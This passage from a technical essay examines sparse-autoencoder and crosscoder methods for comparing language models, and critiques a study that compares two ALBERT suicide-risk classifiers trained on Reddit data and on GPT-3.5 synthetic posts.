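$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right),$$

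which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both. Minder and colleagues showed that the original training method, which penalises each activation multiplied by the sum of the two decoder lengths, can produce a score of 1 for features that both models have.

Shrinkage is one way this can happen. Suppose a feature has activation 1 when it fires, and its true contribution to the base model has length $s$. If we ignore other features, training the crosscoder gives the length $b$ that minimises $(s-b)^2 + \lambda b$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is $b = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, so a weak but real contribution disappears.

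The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. A single shared feature with activation $f$ and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $2f$. Two separate features that always fire together have a penalty of $f + f = 2f$ and reconstruct the activations equally well. The penalty therefore does not favor the single shared feature, which is the correct description.

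To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. Both errors nearly disappeared when they trained the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features, so a split feature uses up two places instead of one. The remaining chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

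Their check looks for the chat model's decoder direction in the base model's activations, so it requires the two models to have the same coordinates. The check wouldn't work for independently trained networks, although the crosscoder would.

BatchTopK may not remove every bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders (2026)* notes that a crosscoder has to rebuild both networks' activations with one set of features, which favours shared features over exclusive ones. A count of exclusive features can therefore be too low as well as too high. Scores from different papers also aren't interchangeable. *Delta-Crosscoder (2026)*, which studies narrow fine-tuning, scores a feature by dividing the length of its base vector by the sum of its two vectors' lengths. If the base vector has length 1 and the chat vector length 3, that score is 0.25, while $\Delta$ is 0.83.

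A crosscoder also provides a joint map that doesn't depend on either network's coordinates. If we join each feature's two decoder vectors end to end, the inner product of two features is

$$\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} ,$$

and rotating either network leaves both terms unchanged. The researcher could then colour the dots by $\Delta$. The sum can hide a difference, though, since two features that overlap strongly in one network and not at all in the other look the same as two that overlap moderately in both.

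### SAEs trained on different text

The text used to train an SAE affects how repeatable its features are. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on each of several datasets. They counted features as matching between the two SAEs in a pair if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features matched when the text came from the model itself, but 13% matched when it came from FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, the shares were 71% and 61%.

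Cho and colleagues suggest that text unlike the model's own training data makes the features less stable. But web text did at least as well as the model's own output in nearly every case, so similarity to the model's own output isn't the whole explanation.

These results show why a seed baseline has to use the same model and text as the comparison. Two SAEs trained on FLAN with different seeds share no more than 13% of their features, so a 13% overlap between an SAE trained on FLAN and one trained on other text would not be evidence that the data had a large effect.

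The amount of text matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on random samples of activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

| Training tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE, ReLU | Shared, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
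| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the large ones, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features would reappear. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. This is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, a different seed might lower the shares further.

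### Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on four tasks

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, removed the SAE seed from the comparison by using a single SAE throughout. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google chat model, separately on four tasks, and passed its activations before and after through the same SAE from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection. With 262,144 features, the cosines between "before" and "after" were:

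| Task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in what the model represents. The contrast may be less surprising than it looks, because the cosine between activations can be 0.96 even when the part that depends on the token has changed a lot. Suppose every activation vector has a common part of length 10 and a token-dependent part of length 2. If fine-tuning rotates the second part by 90° and leaves the first unchanged, the cosine is still $100/104 \approx 0.96$. The SAE subtracts a fixed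 vector before it computes its features. If that removes most of the common part, the features mainly reflect the part that changed.

The SAE's threshold can also exaggerate small changes, because a feature whose activation drops just below the threshold goes to zero. Applying a random change of the same size as the fine-tuning update would show how much of the fall in cosine comes from the SAE alone.

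Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most. The evidence is a count of "flipped" features, which switch on or off when one adds the main directions of change to the original activations. Safety training had 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra selected the directions that caused unusually many flips and listed the ten most affected features for each, so these totals are ten times the number of directions selected, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

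The cosines in the table don't support the claim. At layer 7, safety training changed the SAE features slightly *less* than the other two tasks with 2,000 training examples. (The tool-calling task had only 50.)

A frozen SAE makes maps easy to compare, because its decoder vectors, and therefore the dots, are the same before and after fine-tuning. A researcher can colour each dot by how much its feature's activity changed, and none of the differences can come from the layout or the SAE seed. But the SAE can represent the fine-tuned model only in terms of the old model's features, so if fine-tuning adds a new direction, the map has no dot for it.

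Chopra reports one run per task, so some of the differences between tasks could come from the order of the examples or other random choices. To separate these from the effect of the data, we need several networks per dataset. We can then compute the share of matched features for every pair of networks and run a permutation test, which regroups the networks in every possible way, to see whether pairs trained on the same data match better than pairs trained on different data. With two datasets and three networks per dataset, there are only 10 ways to group the networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four networks per dataset, there are 35 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.029. With one network per dataset, as for two suicide-risk classifiers trained on different data, we can't run the test because no two networks were trained on the same data.

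## Two suicide-risk classifiers trained on different data

In June 2026, Ghanadian and colleagues used UMAP maps to compare two classifiers that label posts as suicidal or non-suicidal. They had fine-tuned the same small language model, ALBERT, once on Reddit posts and once on a mix of Reddit posts and synthetic posts on a wider range of topics. They concluded from the maps and a table of cosine distances that the wider coverage gave the classifier clearer and more monosemantic features for topics such as immigration and family issues.

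### The training sets

The Reddit posts come from the University of Maryland Reddit Suicidality Dataset (UMD), which draws largely on the SuicideWatch forum. The dataset's annotators rated each user's suicide risk, so the researchers joined all of a user's posts into one text. The training set has 561 users.

These posts leave out many known risk factors. Ghanadian's doctoral thesis, *Suicide Ideation Detection from Social Media Using Language Models* (2026), includes a longer version of the study. Ghanadian searched 490 of the Reddit texts with a topic model and found 115 on depression and 55 on family issues, but none on immigration, perfectionism or racism.

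To fill such gaps, Ghanadian (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a list of 14 topics and asked it for suicidal and non-suicidal posts on each. The final mixture combined 748 synthetic posts with 30% of the Reddit training data, so about four-fifths of it was synthetic. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) later added five more risk factors in *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*. The 2026 study cites both versions, so it's unclear which one the second classifier was trained on.

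The training sets differ in more than topic. The augmented set has more texts, and most of them are single posts written by GPT-3.5 rather than everything a Reddit user posted. Any of these differences could change the classifier's features.

### How a feature gets its colour

The researchers used SAEs with 4,096 features on the 768-dimensional activation vectors from each classifier's final layer. They chose this layer because it should hold the high-level information closest to the classifier's decision.

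They then assigned each feature a "dominant topic" in three steps:

1. For each post, take the feature's highest activation on any token.
2. Average these values over all the posts on each topic.
3. Give the feature the topic with the highest average.

If $\bar a_{i,t}$ is the average for feature $i$ on topic $t$, the dominant topic is

$$t^*(i) = \arg\max_t\ \bar a_{i,t} .$$

The researchers then use UMAP to place the decoder vectors in the plane, and colour the features of one topic at a time. The paper compares the two classifiers' maps for perfectionism, immigration and family issues. The Reddit classifier's maps show a few scattered coloured dots for each topic. The augmented classifier's maps show more, often in compact regions inside the map's two large clusters.

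Ghanadian and colleagues interpret a compact region as a set of features that respond selectively to one topic, which they see as a step towards monosemantic features. They interpret scattered dots as a sign of superposition and polysemanticity.

They also caution that UMAP's role is exploratory, that its settings can affect the clusters, and that a feature may respond to topics other than its dominant one. Scattered dots could also reflect real subtopics or useful sharing between related risk factors. Even so, in their conclusion they list the more compact clusters as the first of three findings and describe them as a shift towards monosemantic representations.

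### Every feature gets a topic

The rule colours each feature by the topic with the highest average, however small the lead. Suppose one feature averages 2.0 on immigration posts and 0.1 on every other topic, while another averages 0.51 on immigration and 0.50 on every other topic. Both get the immigration colour, although only the first is selective. A compact group of features like the second would look just as good on the map as a group like the first.

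Topic labels are also unreliable for features that rarely or never fire. A feature that fires on only one post is assigned that post's topic. A feature that never fires has an average of zero on every topic, and common software breaks the tie by choosing the first topic in the list. Unless the researchers removed these dead features, all of them could have been assigned to that topic.

The rule also fixes the total at 4,096 features per dictionary, so the 14 topics average about 293 features each in both classifiers. If the augmented classifier has more features for immigration, it must have fewer for some other topic. The maps can therefore show that features moved from one topic to another, but not that the augmented classifier has more topic-selective features overall.

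The choice of posts used to compute the averages also matters, but the paper doesn't specify it. At least some were probably synthetic, because the topic model found no Reddit texts about immigration, yet the Reddit classifier's map has some immigration features. The synthetic test set described in the thesis has 318 posts, or about 23 per topic if evenly spread. With so few posts, chance would determine the dominant topic of many weakly selective features.

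### More dots are not tighter dots

A topic with more coloured dots looks denser even if the dots are scattered at random. If $n$ dots fall at random on a map of area $A$, the average distance from one to its nearest neighbour is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A/n} .$$

Going from 20 dots to 180 cuts this distance to a third, and some of the 180 will clump by chance. To separate the effect of the number of dots from that of their arrangement, a researcher would have to compare each map with random colourings with the same number of dots.

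The paper doesn't report the number of coloured dots, a measure of compactness, the UMAP settings, or any repeated runs. Ghanadian's thesis adds maps for ten more topics, including hopelessness and unemployment, which makes the selection of topics less of a concern, but it gives no scores for them either.

An increase in immigration features would be plausible, but it might come from the SAE rather than the classifier, because SAEs tend to miss subjects that are rare in their training text. If each SAE was trained on its own classifier's training set, the augmented classifier's SAE had immigration posts in its training text, while the other had few or none. Training both SAEs on the same text would remove this difference.

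The SAEs may also have been trained on very little text. The classifiers read at most 512 tokens of each input, so the Reddit training set supplies at most 287,000 activation vectors. Even when Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million tokens, most of the learned features had no match in SAEs trained on far more text. If the classifiers' SAEs were trained only on the classifiers' training sets, training them with another seed could easily give each classifier a different set of immigration features.

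The two large clusters might separate features that push the classifier towards "suicidal" from those that push it towards "non-suicidal", or live features from dead ones whose directions have hardly changed since the start of training. Colouring the dots by their effect on the classifier's output, and then by firing rate, would test both explanations. If the first explanation is right, a topic might look compact because most of its features push the output the same way.

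Even a reliable difference in compactness wouldn't measure superposition or polysemanticity, since scattered features can be monosemantic and a tight clump can include a polysemantic feature. Ghanadian and colleagues say that the Reddit classifier's directions "appear to respond to multiple phenomena", but this is a claim about activations. They collected the 100 posts that most activate each feature, which could have helped test the claim, but report no results from them.

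### The cosine distances

In the second part of the study, the researchers measure how much each classifier's responses to posts on a topic differ from its responses to Reddit posts unrelated to suicide. They average the responses for each topic and compute the cosine distance between that average and the average for the unrelated posts.

The table below gives their results, along with the number of Reddit texts on each topic that the thesis's topic model found.

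| Topic | Reddit texts, out of 490 | Distance, Reddit classifier | Distance, augmented classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 25 | 0.178 | 0.513 | +0.33 |
| Financial crisis | 0 | 0.213 | 0.524 | +0.31 |
| Family issues | 55 | 0.199 | 0.466 | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | 52 | 0.049 | 0.268 | +0.22 |
| Racism | 0 | 0.024 | 0.239 | +0.22 |
| Anger | 0 | 0.033 | 0.237 | +0.20 |
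| Bullying | 8 | 0.019 | 0.206 | +0.19 |
| Immigration | 0 | 0.015 | 0.199 | +0.18 |
| Perfectionism | 0 | 0.041 | 0.153 | +0.11 |
| Death of a loved one | 0 | 0.108 | 0.212 | +0.10 |
| Education | 30 | 0.077 | 0.125 | +0.05 |
| Hopelessness | 9 | 0.217 | 0.200 | −0.02 |
| Unemployment | 30 | 0.903 | 0.824 | −0.08 |

The distance rises for 11 of the 13 topics, often by a lot. For relationship problems, the angle between the two averages grows from 35° to 61°. A rise of 0.092 for depression also appears in the paper's text but not in its table.

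If the synthetic posts helped by filling gaps, the topics missing from the Reddit data should have gained most. The six missing topics gained 0.19 on average and the other seven gained 0.14, a small difference given how widely the changes vary. Two of the three largest gains were for relationship problems and family issues, which were already in the Reddit data.

The topic model found 55 texts about family issues in the Reddit data but only 20 in the augmented set, which is more than twice as large. These counts are rough. Adding 30% of the Reddit data to the synthetic posts should have added about 16 texts on family issues, but the count rose by only one.

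The explanations for the two falls in distance are weak. Ghanadian and colleagues suggest that hopelessness is hard to separate because it overlaps with depression and anxiety. But the table compares each topic with unrelated Reddit posts, so overlap between two risk factors wouldn't directly lower either one's distance. For unemployment, they suggest the distance was already near its maximum and the fall is a small fluctuation. But if a change of 0.08 is a fluctuation, then education's smaller gain of 0.05 is one too.

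The Reddit classifier's distance for unemployment is also strangely large, more than four times its distance for any other topic. Education has the same number of Reddit texts but a distance of only 0.077. A few unusual test posts might be responsible, so the individual posts are worth checking before interpreting this row.

### Why the table doesn't check the map

The maps show decoder vectors, while the table compares average responses to texts, yet Ghanadian and colleagues say that the cosine analysis confirms the effect they saw on the maps. If we kept both SAEs' encoders and randomly reassigned the decoder vectors, all of length one, among the features, the activations and every number in the table would stay the same, but the coloured dots would scatter across the map.

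The table also doesn't show whether the classifier separates topics from one another. If it responded the same way to immigration and bullying but differently to unrelated posts, both topics would have large distances. Comparing immigration posts with posts on the other risk factors would come closer to measuring what the researchers call topic selectivity.

### Synthetic style

Because the topic posts are synthetic and the unrelated posts are real Reddit text, the distance can reflect differences in style and emotional tone as well as topic. Only the augmented classifier was trained on synthetic text, so it may have learned to respond more strongly to the way GPT-3.5 writes.

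A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose all posts produce a common response of length 1, and synthetic posts also produce a perpendicular response of length $s$ that depends only on their style. The distance between synthetic and real posts is then

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} .$$

With $s = 0.175$ the distance is 0.015, and with $s = 0.75$ it is 0.20. These distances match the two for immigration, even though the posts in this example produce no response to immigration. A style response shared by all synthetic posts would also tend to give many topics similar distances. In the augmented classifier, nine of the 13 distances lie between 0.125 and 0.268.

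Style can't explain everything, because the distances for family issues, relationship problems, financial crisis and unemployment are much larger. The synthetic posts also include both labels, so the classifier couldn't choose a label just by recognising GPT-3.5's style. But it can learn phrases that distinguish the two labels in synthetic text. In the examples printed in the thesis, the non-suicidal posts usually describe a problem and then a recovery through therapy, a support group or a new job.

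The styles differ measurably. On a standard readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, the Reddit texts average 82.5 and the synthetic posts 75.8. Given the thesis's standard deviations of 10 to 11 and several hundred texts in each set, this gap is about 11 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, although the thesis reports that it isn't statistically significant.

The classifiers' test scores also fit the style explanation. On synthetic test posts, the thesis reports an F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, of 0.70 for the Reddit classifier and 0.88 for the augmented one. On real Reddit posts, the F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.88, and the augmented classifier's accuracy was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.87. The augmented classifier's advantage therefore appears mostly on synthetic text, which only it was trained on. We would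 expect the same result if the synthetic posts taught it about topics missing from Reddit, so we can't use the scores to choose between the two explanations.

### Two descriptions of the calculation

The paper's descriptions of the responses differ. In the methods, the researchers represent each post by every SAE feature's highest activation on any token. In the results, they average the activation vectors over all the tokens in a post. Elsewhere in the methods, they describe averaging the classifier's own activation vectors, which wouldn't involve the SAE.

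The choice can greatly change the distance. In a topic post of 100 tokens, one feature might fire on a single token with strength 10, while another fires on every token with strength 1. In unrelated posts, only the second feature fires, again with strength 1 on every token.

| Method | Topic post | Unrelated post | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.90 |
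| Average activation | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.005 |

Using the highest activation also makes the result depend on length, because a longer post gives each feature more chances to fire strongly. If the unrelated Reddit posts and the synthetic posts differ in length, that alone could change the distances.

The description also affects the explanation for unemployment. A distance based on SAE activations can't exceed 1, because those activations can't be negative, so 0.903 is close to the maximum. The classifier's own activations can be negative, so a distance based on them can be as high as 2.

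### A test of topic compactness

A researcher could test the claim about compactness without using a map:

1. Train several classifiers on each dataset and several SAEs on each classifier, changing only the seeds. Use the same text for all the SAEs.
2. Divide a set of topic-labelled posts into two halves and assign topics to the features separately on each half. Keep only the features that fire on enough posts and get the same topic both times.
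3. Find each remaining feature's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine, and compute the share that have the same topic.
4. Shuffle the topics among the features many times and recompute the share, keeping the number of features per topic the same.

The second step removes most of the unselective features, because the two assignments of a feature with no real preference among 14 topics agree only about 7% of the time. The fourth step corrects for the number of features in each topic. When $n$ of $N$ features have a given topic, the expected share after shuffling is $(n-1)/(N-1)$.

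Suppose ten features form five pairs (A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H and I–J), and each feature's nearest neighbour is the other member of its pair. Suppose also that both classifiers have the same geometry but different numbers of immigration features.

| | Reddit classifier | Augmented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration features | A, B | A, B, C, D, E, G |
| Those whose nearest neighbour is also an immigration feature | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
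| Share | 100% | 67% |
| Expected share after shuffling | 11% | 56% |
| Shuffles with a share at least as high | 5 of 45 (11%) | 130 of 210 (62%) |

The augmented classifier's immigration features are barely more clustered than they would be by chance. The Reddit classifier's two are as clustered as possible, although two features are too few to rule out chance. The augmented classifier's map would probably still look more organised, because it would have three times as many coloured dots and two coloured pairs instead of one.

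The same thing can happen in a full dictionary. Among 4,096 features, the share of same-topic neighbours expected by chance is about 1% for a group of 40 immigration features and about 10% for a group of 400. If the observed shares were 5% and 15%, the larger group would have more same-topic neighbours but would be less clustered relative to chance.

Shuffling the features' topics is a lenient test, because features that fire on the same posts get the same topic however we label the posts. If A and B are near-duplicates, they will match even when the labels mean nothing. A stricter test is to shuffle the labels of the *posts* and then reassign every feature's topic. A and B will then match in every shuffle, so their agreement no longer counts as evidence that the classifier groups features by topic. The number of features per topic can change in these shuffles, so the researcher should compare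 how far each share exceeds $(n-1)/(N-1)$.

The test posts also need a better comparison. Researchers could compare synthetic posts about immigration with synthetic posts on everyday subjects, written by the same model in the same format. They could instead use only real posts, but the existing data includes too few on these topics. The fifth of the Reddit data reserved for testing would contain about 11 texts on family issues, five on relationship problems and none on immigration. Researchers would have to collect real posts on the missing topics, which is difficult with such sensitive material.

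A third classifier would help separate the effect of topic coverage from that of synthetic style. Researchers could train it on the same 30% of the Reddit data plus the 646 posts described in the thesis that GPT-3.5 wrote without a list of topics. If wider topic coverage makes the features more compact, the features of the classifier trained with the topic list should have more same-topic neighbours, relative to chance, than the third classifier's. If the two score about the same and both score higher than the Reddit classifier, the synthetic text itself is the more likely cause.

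One result suggests that the topic list may matter less than the synthetic text. When Ghanadian trained ALBERT on GPT-3.5's posts alone, F1 on real Reddit posts was 0.79 with or without the list. On synthetic test posts, the list raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82. These scores measure only the classifiers' predictions, so the list could still have changed how the features are arranged.
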